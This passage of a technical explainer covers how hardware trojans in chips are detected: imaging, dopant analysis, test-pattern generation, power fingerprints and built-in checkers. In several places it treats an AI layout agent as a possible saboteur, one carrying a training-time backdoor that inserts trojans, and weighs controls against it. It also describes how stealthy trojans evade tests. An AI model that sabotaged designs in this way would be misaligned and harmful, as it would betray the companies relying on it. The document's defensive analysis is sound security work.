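To remedy this, Dorschel and colleagues told the design software not to use the nine cell types that make up the five identical 28-nanometre pairs. Each type has eight variants, so this took 72 constraints. The processor's area grew by only 0.013%, its timing worsened by 0.047% and its power use rose by 0.022%. An attacker could still take the excluded cells from the library, but those cells would no longer resemble any that belonged in the layout.

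These overheads are for one small processor, and they might be higher for a circuit with far more XOR gates, such as a cipher. Someone also has to check that an AI agent obeyed the constraints, but this only requires searching the final netlist for 72 cell names.

A library's users need to do the analysis only once, and the researchers ran theirs on a laptop. For the 28-nanometre images, finding the vias took about 20 hours and manual review took two to four hours. A company with full access to the library could read the via positions from its files instead of using a microscope. The researchers want library makers to ensure that no two cell types share a via pattern, which would solve the problem for every customer.

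### Changes in the doping

A factory can also alter a transistor without changing any shape that an ordinary inspection would show. The factory makes silicon useful for transistors by adding small amounts of other elements, called dopants. Some dopants produce n-type silicon and others p-type, and a transistor works only if each region has the right type.

Becker and colleagues designed trojans that use the wrong dopant type in parts of a few transistors. One altered inverter outputs 1 whatever its input. Its metal, gate material and transistor outlines are identical to the original's, so comparing those layers does not reveal the change.

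The main example is a random-number generator modelled on the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. It should produce 128 unpredictable bits, but with the trojan its output depends on only *n* unpredictable bits, and the attacker chooses *n*. With *n* = 32, the output has about 4.3 billion possible values, few enough for an ordinary computer to try them all. The output still passed the generator's self-test and a standard set of statistical tests for randomness. In a second example, the trojan created a hidden side channel in a protected AES-style S-box.

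In *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) detected dopant-level changes that Becker and colleagues had considered practically invisible a year earlier. Sugawara's team removed the layers of a test chip down to the contacts, where the metal meets the silicon, and examined it under an electron microscope. Differently doped regions charge differently under the beam, so they differed in brightness. The team could distinguish all four combinations of dopant and surrounding silicon.

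Dopant-sensitive imaging can require up to 16 times as many images as imaging a metal layer. DiBattista and colleagues use the same effect at 10 nanometres to locate the large doped areas around transistors, but that is easier than checking each transistor. Dorschel and colleagues expect dopant-sensitive images of a whole chip to be extremely costly. Dopant changes are therefore detectable in principle, but a routine inspection would probably miss them.

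A layout tool is a less likely source of such a trojan. The doped regions are shapes in the layout file, and LVS relies on them to tell the two types of transistor apart. Transistor-level LVS should therefore detect the wrong type, unless the change was made only at the factory.

### Machine learning for noisy images

Careful preparation is slow, so some laboratories work more quickly and roughly, then clean up the images with software. In *DEEP-LENS*, Maitra, Chakraborty and Mukhopadhyay (2026) removed a processor from the circuit board of a small connected device and dissolved its package in acid. Another acid stripped off the wiring within minutes but left debris and uneven texture that interfered with traditional image-processing programs.

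DEEP-LENS is a diffusion model that turns such an image into a clean drawing of the cells. The researchers measured its accuracy by dividing the area where the drawn and true shapes overlap by the total area they cover. A perfect drawing scores 1, and DEEP-LENS scored 0.908. An earlier neural network scored 0.898, but the researchers trained it for 100 passes through the data and DEEP-LENS for 2,000, so the comparison is weak evidence of which design is better.

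To imitate trojans, the researchers added and deleted shapes in the layout images, not on the chip. The software found about 91% of the shapes present only in the chip and 97% of those present only in the layout. If its errors were independent, it would almost certainly find at least one shape in a trojan with 25 separate shapes. But the paper does not report how often the software raises a false alarm, which matters on a chip with millions of shapes. Swapping look-alike cells might also leave no extra shape to find.

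The paper's description of the model raises another doubt, because it calls the true layout the image that guides the network. If the network received that image during testing as well as training, it could have copied part of the answer, which would make the scores too high.

The test covered 156 by 156 micrometres, about 0.2% of the chip, at 23 nanometres per pixel. Maitra and colleagues write that the method would scale to processes as small as 2 nanometres because their microscope can resolve 1 nanometre. They did not test that, and their acid treatment might not leave such small structures clean enough to photograph.

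### X-ray imaging

X-rays pass through a chip, so in principle a laboratory can image its wiring without removing any layers. A computer combines views from many angles into a three-dimensional picture, as in a medical CT scan. The difficulty is getting enough detail over a large enough area in a reasonable time.

| Equipment | Smallest detail | Time and area |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial laboratory scanners | 300 nm to 1 µm | Varies |
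| Experimental scanner at the US standards institute NIST | 75–80 nm | Just over 10 hours for a region about 25 by 10 µm |
| Synchrotron, a large accelerator that produces intense X-rays | 4 nm | 40 hours for one small sample |

The first two rows come from Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*. They imaged part of a 130-nanometre chip with wires 160 nanometres wide. The new detector cut the imaging time from about 240 hours to ten, and they estimate that two hours would have given a similar image. One square millimetre contains about 4,000 regions of the size they imaged, so scanning it all would take more than four years at ten hours per region, or 11 months at two. The researchers also ground the sample down to six circuit layers before the scan, so this inspection also destroyed the chip.

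The 4-nanometre result described in the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* came from the Swiss Light Source. Fattaruso, in *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips*, reports that a stronger beam could in theory cut data collection from 40 hours to one. But in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*, Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025), some of whom set the record, write that such methods are still too slow for large-scale inspection. They hope to save time by exploiting a chip's regular layers and straight wires.

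Synchrotron experiments still tend to examine a chosen part of a chip. In November, *BeST* (2026) described a scan of one region of a commercial 40-nanometre microcontroller at a synchrotron in Hamburg, again after thinning the chip from the back. For now, X-rays are better suited to checking a spot that is already under suspicion than to checking a whole chip.

### Recovering a netlist from the chip

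Images could also help against a dishonest layout tool if a laboratory used the RTL as the golden reference instead of the tool's layout file. The laboratory would identify every cell in the images, trace the wires and write a new netlist, which an equivalence checker could compare with the RTL. Because this comparison would not use the tool's layout or final netlist, it would expose a trojan that changed the logic whether the tool or the factory had added it.

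In *Genetic Algorithm-Assisted Golden-Free Standard Cell Library Extraction from SEM Images*, Zhu, Wilson and colleagues automated an early step of this work for laboratories that lack even the cell library. Their program converts each row of contacts into a string of symbols and searches for recurring sequences, as a reader might find words in text without spaces. It found all 36 cell types in a 90-nanometre AES layout and all 41 in a 32-nanometre one. For the older cipher DES, it found 92% of cell types at 90 nanometres and 88% at 32 nanometres.

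It missed five cell types because each occurred only once in its layout. That is a serious weakness for finding trojans, since an attacker could choose a rare cell. It also split three types of buffer into inverters, which may matter less because two inverters in a row compute the same function as a buffer.

Zhu and colleagues used images of the layout files, which lack the noise and damage in real photographs. Their program also finds only the outlines of cell types, so a laboratory would still have to work out what each type does and follow the wires through every metal layer. Look-alike cells would remain a problem, because software that cannot distinguish an XOR gate from an XNOR gate could put the wrong one in the netlist.

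## What tests on finished chips can detect

Inspecting a chip under a microscope is slow and usually destroys it. Switching it on and measuring it takes seconds or minutes, so a company can test every chip it sells. Tests can also measure properties that aren't in the layout file, such as the chip's actual power draw and the clock speed at which it starts to make errors. But a test can reveal a hidden circuit only if the circuit has a measurable effect during the test.

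### Production tests

Factories test chips for manufacturing defects, mostly with input patterns that a program calculates from the netlist. The program models simple faults, such as a wire stuck at 0 or 1, and searches for inputs that would make them change an output. Flip-flops deep inside a chip are hard to control from its pins, so designers link them into scan chains. In test mode, the tester shifts a chosen value into every flip-flop, runs the clock for one cycle and shifts the results out.

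Functional tests run the chip in its normal mode, for example by encrypting known messages. Some chips also go through burn-in, a period of hours or days at high temperature and voltage that makes weak chips fail before sale.

Engineers judge a set of patterns by its fault coverage, the share of assumed faults it would reveal. For the circuit y = (a AND b) OR c, four patterns are enough for full coverage:

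| a | b | c | Correct y | Stuck wires that this pattern reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | a, b or y stuck at 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | a, c or y stuck at 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | b, c or y stuck at 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | c or y stuck at 0 |

The trojan in the equivalence-checking example flips y when a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1. None of the four test patterns has those values, so the altered circuit passes with 100% coverage. Tehranipoor and Koushanfar make the same point about real chips in *A Survey of Hardware Trojan Taxonomy and Detection*. The patterns come from a netlist without the trojan, so even full coverage of every type of manufacturing fault does not guarantee that the tests will detect an added circuit.

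A layout tool might also write its trojan into the final netlist. The test-pattern generator would then target the trojan's gates along with the others and might find inputs that activate them. But it would calculate the expected outputs from the same netlist, so the tester would accept the trojan's output as correct. Engineers can avoid this by calculating the expected outputs from the RTL.

### The odds of hitting a trigger

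Suppose a trojan waits for one exact 64-bit value, and a tester tries a billion random values a second. On average, the tester needs 2⁶⁴ trials to find it:

2⁶⁴ ÷ 1,000,000,000 ≈ 1.84 × 10¹⁰ seconds ≈ 585 years

A five-minute test would have about a 1 in 61 million chance.

A trigger that compares 64 bits needs many gates. An attacker with less space can instead use a few rare signals, which are wires inside the chip that almost always have the same value. In *DETERRENT*, Gohil, Patnaik and colleagues (2022) count a signal as rare if it takes one of its values less than 10% of the time. If four independent signals each take their rare value 10% of the time, about one random pattern in 10,000 activates all four. With 12 signals, the odds fall to one in a trillion.

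Real testers that use scan chains run far fewer than a billion trials a second. If the AES block's 2,995 flip-flops formed one chain and shifted at 40 million steps a second, loading a pattern would take 75 microseconds. At that rate, the four-signal trigger would fire in under a second on average, but the 12-signal one would take more than two years. Chips have several chains so that patterns load faster, but random testing still works only against fairly simple triggers.

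### Patterns aimed at rare signals

Testers can improve their odds of triggering a trojan by choosing patterns that activate rare signals. MERO, an early method from 2009, starts with random patterns and simulates the clean netlist to identify the rare signals. *Design for Trust utilizing Rareness Reduction* (2023) describes how MERO then flips input bits until every rare signal has taken its rare value at least *N* times. If *N* is large, some pattern will probably activate all of a trigger's signals at once.

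MERO does poorly on larger circuits. Gohil and colleagues cite trigger coverage of 0.2% for a small MIPS processor with 23,511 gates, about the size of the AES block. *AdaTest* (2022) attributes this kind of failure partly to how MERO changes bits, which explores only a small part of the possible patterns.

Later methods look for large groups of rare signals that one test pattern can activate together. 150 rare signals form about 20 million possible groups of four, but a pattern that activates 50 of the signals at once covers 230,300 of those groups. TARMAC samples large groups at random and uses a SAT solver to find inputs that activate them. DETERRENT trains a reinforcement learning agent that adds one signal at a time. The agent's reward is the square of the group's size, as long as some input can activate the whole group.

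Gohil and colleagues inserted 100 random four-signal trojans into each of several circuits and counted how many triggers each method activated:

| Circuit | Gates | Random patterns | Standard production-test tool | TARMAC | TGRL | DETERRENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c2670 | 775 | 10% | 27% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| c5315 | 2,307 | 37% | 5% | 61% | 94% | 99% |
| c6288 | 2,416 | 54% | 4% | 100% | 85% | 99% |
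| c7552 | 3,513 | 10% | 4% | 73% | 71% | 85% |
| MIPS processor | 23,511 | 0% | 0% | 100% | Not tested | 97% |

The production-test tool used far fewer patterns than the others, 796 for the processor compared with 25,000 for TARMAC. Its low scores therefore reflect its purpose of finding manufacturing defects quickly. DETERRENT needed only 1,304 patterns for the processor. The paper also reports an average 169-fold reduction in patterns across seven other circuits, but two of them account for nearly all of it. For the other five, the reduction ranged from 1% to about fivefold.

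These are good results against one kind of trigger. The tests assumed that the tester can set every flip-flop through scan chains, but a trojan's own counter would not be on a chain, so a trojan that counts for hours before acting would probably escape detection. *Trojan Playground* (2023) also points out that TGRL's developers did not test it on any of the standard trojan benchmarks.

#### Processors without a netlist

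A company that buys a finished processor usually has no netlist from which to calculate test patterns. For this case, *COVERT* (Hasan, Paria and colleagues, 2026) used a similar open-source processor to find signals that rarely change when ordinary programs run. A language model described the event that changes each signal, such as an attempt to read memory at a misaligned address, and wrote a short program to cause it. If a program failed, the model received the error and tried again.

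The researchers then ran the programs on two other processors. The programs triggered 253 of the 304 rarest events (83%) on the first and 86 of 101 (85%) on the second. For triggers that need a sequence of events, coverage on the first processor ranged from about 60% in the unit that fetches instructions to nearly 100% in the arithmetic unit. The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, so newer models might do better.

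But the experiment measured how many events the programs triggered, not whether a buyer would notice a trojan. Both target processors were open designs running in a simulator, where the researchers could see every signal. The buyer of a real chip sees mainly its outputs, and a trojan that copies a key may not change them. The researchers also excluded signals in the original processor that never changed while the ordinary programs ran, although an attacker might prefer those signals.

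### Power fingerprints

A trojan can affect a chip's power use even before its trigger fires. Its transistors leak a little current, and some of its gates may switch while the chip runs. In *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting*, Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues (2007) turned this into a test:

1. Engineers run the same inputs on a few chips and record their power use, temperature or electromagnetic emissions.
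2. They take those chips apart to confirm that they contain no trojan.
3. They combine the records into a fingerprint, which includes how much clean chips normally differ.
4. They run the same inputs on the remaining chips and reject any that do not fit.

In power simulations, Agrawal and colleagues detected trojans 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the main circuit. They expected that finding even smaller trojans in chips with tens or hundreds of millions of transistors would require changing the chip's design.

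The difficulty is that no two chips are exactly alike. Small differences in transistor dimensions and doping make some chips draw more power than others, an effect called process variation. Suppose a trojan adds 0.01% to a chip's power, clean chips vary with a standard deviation of 5%, and each reading has a further 1% of random noise. Averaging many readings of the same chip removes only the noise:

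| Readings averaged | Remaining noise | Variation between chips | Trojan's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 5% | 0.01% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 5% | 0.01% |

Averaging many power readings from a chip cancels out the noise, which is different in every reading. It doesn't cancel out differences between chips, because a chip that draws 5% more power than the average chip does so in every reading. A limit that rejects 5% of clean chips would reject about 5.02% of chips with the trojan, which makes the test almost useless.

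Averaging over many chips would help in theory, but engineers would need about 10 million chips with the trojan and 10 million without it to reach the leakage t-test's threshold of 4.5. Agrawal and colleagues did better than this simple calculation suggests because they analysed the shape of the whole power trace, and process variation affects some features of a trace less than others.

An effect of 0.01% is realistic for a small trojan in a large circuit. *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (Saravanan, Paria and colleagues, 2026) describes trojans hidden inside library cells. Each altered cell works normally until a rare combination of inputs has occurred in a chosen sequence. Ten such cells added 0.02% to the power consumption of an AES design with 160,756 gates. In a communication circuit with 1,990 gates, ten cells added 1.49%, which would be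 much easier to detect.

None of these trojans fired during 100,000 random tests, and MERO and a newer pattern generator, LATENT, also missed them. Equivalence checking missed them because the altered and clean designs have the same netlist and differ only inside the cells. The study did not measure power on manufactured chips, so it doesn't show how well a power fingerprint would work.

#### A trojan in every chip

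All of these tests assume that engineers have some clean chips. Knechtel and colleagues object that a company that distrusts its factory cannot rely on having any. If an AI layout tool puts a trojan in the layout file, every chip made from that file contains it, so none are clean. If a clean chip would draw 100 milliwatts on average and the trojan adds 0.01, engineers would record 100.01 as normal. Taking a few chips apart would not correct this fingerprint if the laboratory compared them with the same layout file, because the trojan would be in both.

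Newer statistical methods have the same weakness. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) trains a model on the power traces of normal devices and flags deviations. This helps against new trojans because it needs no examples of attacks, but if all the training devices contained the same trojan, the model would learn its power use as normal.

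### Comparing a chip with itself

Neighbouring parts of one chip come out of the factory with similar deviations, so engineers can use one part as a reference for another. Du, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Self-Referencing*, divide a chip into regions and choose inputs that keep one region busy while the others are nearly idle. For each pair of regions, they calculate the relative difference in current:

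S = (I₁ − I₂) ÷ I₁

Suppose two regions normally draw 1 milliampere each, but on this chip every region draws 5% more than average. Both then draw 1.05 milliamperes, and S is still 0. If a trojan raises the second region's current by 1%, to 1.0605 milliamperes, S becomes −0.01. If the chip is divided into 100 equal regions, a trojan in one region that adds 0.01% to the whole chip's current adds 1% to that region's current. Measuring each region separately therefore makes the trojan's relative effect larger, and comparing regions removes most of the variation between chips.

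Du and colleagues report that the method can find trojans smaller than 0.01% of a circuit's area, even when the voltage at which transistors switch on varies by up to 20%. They tested it with simulations and measurements on an FPGA, including on a processor with about 100,000 transistors. Modern chips have billions of transistors, so the method would need very many regions and suitable inputs for each.

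Engineers still need to know what S should be to make this comparison. If every chip contains the trojan, they cannot learn this from other chips and must simulate a clean design instead. That simulation would have to predict the regions' currents to better than 1%, which is difficult but far more realistic than predicting the whole chip's power to 0.01%. A layout tool could also spread a trojan across several regions to reduce the difference, though the trojan's parts would then need longer wires.

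Another approach compares the chip's emissions before and after the trojan is triggered. In *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans*, Tahghigh and Salmani (2026) measure how clearly a chip's electromagnetic emissions fall into separate groups. In AES-128 designs with four different trojans, they could easily tell when a trojan was active. The method needs no trojan-free chip for comparison, but it works only if the test happens to set off the trigger. *Early Detection of Hardware Trojans Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations* (2026) also treats dormant trojans as a separate case, because their effect on power is much subtler and process variation can hide it.

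Delay can also serve as a fingerprint, since a trojan sometimes slows the wire it connects to enough for a precise delay test to detect. But engineers have to test a path that includes that wire, and variation in speed between chips can hide the slowdown.

### Learned detectors and industrial netlists

Some programs look for trojans in a netlist by treating it as a graph of gates and connections. They do not measure silicon, so they could help with a finished chip only if a laboratory had first recovered its netlist from images.

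Public test circuits for such detectors usually have a few thousand gates. Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025), in *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, built much larger ones, with up to 1.78 million nodes and 9.68 million connections. They added trojan-like circuits around signals that are hard to control or observe, then tried three detectors trained on small public designs:

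- HW2VEC could not process the four largest designs. On the second-smallest, it did no better than chance at finding the rarest signals.
- Netwise processed all the designs, but became less sensitive on the four largest.
- NetVGE did best, with an accuracy of 49–70%. It found some of the affected areas but not the exact trigger logic.

A trigger and its payload can be many gates apart, so a detector has to examine a large part of the circuit to connect them. Detectors often divide a large netlist into pieces to save memory, which can put the trigger and payload in different pieces. In an experiment by Popryho and colleagues, detectors trained on small circuits worked poorly on large ones. They conclude that more training data alone would not solve the problem, but the experiment does not establish this because they did not retrain the detectors on large designs. They also did not test language-model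 agents that can run simulations and other checking programs.

The added circuits passed equivalence checking only because the researchers set the checker to keep every trigger inactive. Engineers checking a real layout would not do that, so the result does not weaken the case for equivalence checking.

### Leakage, speed and wear

Tests on finished chips are most useful for properties that earlier checks can only estimate. A leakage t-test on a real chip captures the effects of the wires, power grid and noise that a simulation has to model, along with effects that nobody thought to model. It needs no clean reference chip, because it compares the same chip's behaviour with different inputs. A leak that the layout tool has built into every chip is therefore no harder to find than a leak in only one.

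Detection still depends on the test conditions. A laboratory that tested at several voltages and clock speeds would have had a much better chance of catching Ghandali and colleagues' altered PRESENT chips, which leaked only when they were clocked too fast. It would also have noticed that the chips were slow for such a small circuit.

Burn-in can reveal some early wear. With an activation energy of 0.9 electronvolts, Black's equation implies that a wire ages about 19 times as fast at 150 °C as at 105 °C. Two days of burn-in would correspond to about 38 days of normal use. This test would remove chips with severe defects, but a wire weakened enough to fail after two years would survive.

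Reproducing two years of wear would take about 39 days at 150 °C, which is too long to test every chip but practical for a sample. A layout tool's mistake or sabotage would affect every chip, so a few dozen might be enough to expose it. The test program must also send a realistic current through the weak wire, because a wire that carries a large current only during one unusual calculation could survive the test.

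Destructively testing a small sample is much less useful against a factory that alters only a few chips. *TPAD* (Wu, Ganesan and colleagues, 2015) gives the extreme case of one altered chip in a batch of 10,000. Engineers would have to destroy 99% of the batch to have a 99% chance of finding it.

Tests can also miss a trojan because an attacker can choose a trigger that takes longer to activate than any practical test lasts. Most tests look for a known kind of attack. A laboratory that measures only power consumption could miss a leak through electromagnetic emissions, and one that looks only for first-order leakage could miss a second-order leak.

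### Checking during use

If a chip checks itself while it works, testers don't have to guess a trojan's trigger, because the check is running whenever the trojan fires. Wu and colleagues designed TPAD to provide such checks. They assume that the layout tools and the factory may be malicious, but that the RTL is trustworthy.

TPAD adds a second circuit, called a predictor, beside each block of logic. The predictor takes the block's inputs and calculates a few check bits that the correct output should have. A checker calculates the same bits from the actual output and raises an alarm if they differ. Suppose the correct output is 1011, and the check bits are:

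- check 1 = bit 1 XOR bit 3 = 1 XOR 1 = 0
- check 2 = bit 2 XOR bit 3 XOR bit 4 = 0 XOR 1 XOR 1 = 0

A trojan changes the output to 0111. Both check bits become 1, so the checker raises an alarm. An ordinary parity bit, which records only whether the number of ones is odd or even, would miss the change because both outputs contain three ones.

An attacker who knows which bits each check combines can choose a change that leaves the results the same. TPAD therefore selects the combinations at random and hides them with switchboxes, small circuits that can either cross a pair of wires or leave them straight. The company loads the correct settings after manufacture. With *r* check bits, the chance of detecting a change to many output bits is about:

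1 − 0.5ʳ

This gives 87.5% for three check bits and 99.6% for eight.

A layout tool with access to the whole design could still make matching changes to the block and its predictor. To prevent this, a trusted script writes separate RTL for the checking circuits, and the tools lay out these circuits and the rest of the design in separate runs, each without access to the other part. Another simple script then merges the layouts. The tools never receive the switchbox settings.

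The cost depends heavily on the circuit:

| Circuit | Extra area | Extra power | Share of logic attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRISC processor | 114–165% | 34–61% | 87.5–99.6% |
| Data compressor | 27% | 9% | 99.998% |
| 128-point Fourier transform | 7.4% | 7% | 99% |

The processor more than doubles in size because its predictor repeats much of the original logic. The other two circuits are easier to check. The compressor, for example, decompresses its output and compares it with the input. Wu and colleagues built the compressor as a 65-nanometre chip and simulated the other two circuits.

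The experiments imitated logic attacks by flipping random bits at random times, so the detection rates apply to an attacker who doesn't know how the checks work. A better-informed attacker would have to work out the switchbox settings. Even if the attacker guessed each setting correctly 95% of the time, the chance of getting all 64 right for one check bit would be 0.95⁶⁴, or about 3.8%.

The same checks can catch accidental errors, including wrong results that a processor produces without reporting a fault. Unlike power fingerprints, they raise no false alarms when the logic works correctly. But they detect a trojan only after it has acted, so the surrounding system needs a way to stop or recover.

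TPAD does not detect a trojan that leaks a key through power use or radio signals without changing any output, so it would miss Perez and Pagliarini's oscillator. Monitoring temperature might sometimes help. Forte, Bao and Srivastava propose using the thermal sensors already on many chips to look for unusual heat when a trojan becomes active. Their method needs little extra hardware, but a very small trojan may not produce enough heat to notice.

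An attacker could also disconnect the checker from the real circuit and feed it valid data from earlier. Wu and colleagues estimate that the smallest attack of this general kind on the OpenRISC processor would need 396 extra transistors. They rely on X-ray or infrared inspection to find the added transistors, and acknowledge that this becomes difficult if the attacker hides them in place of filler cells.

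For a company that uses AI agents, keeping the two layout runs separate may be the hardest requirement. If one agent lays out both parts, or writes the scripts that divide and merge them, it has the information needed to make matching changes. Two copies of the same model might not be enough either, since both would contain any backdoor planted in training. The company would need unrelated tools for the two parts, and people or simple trusted programs would have to control the scripts and the switchbox settings.
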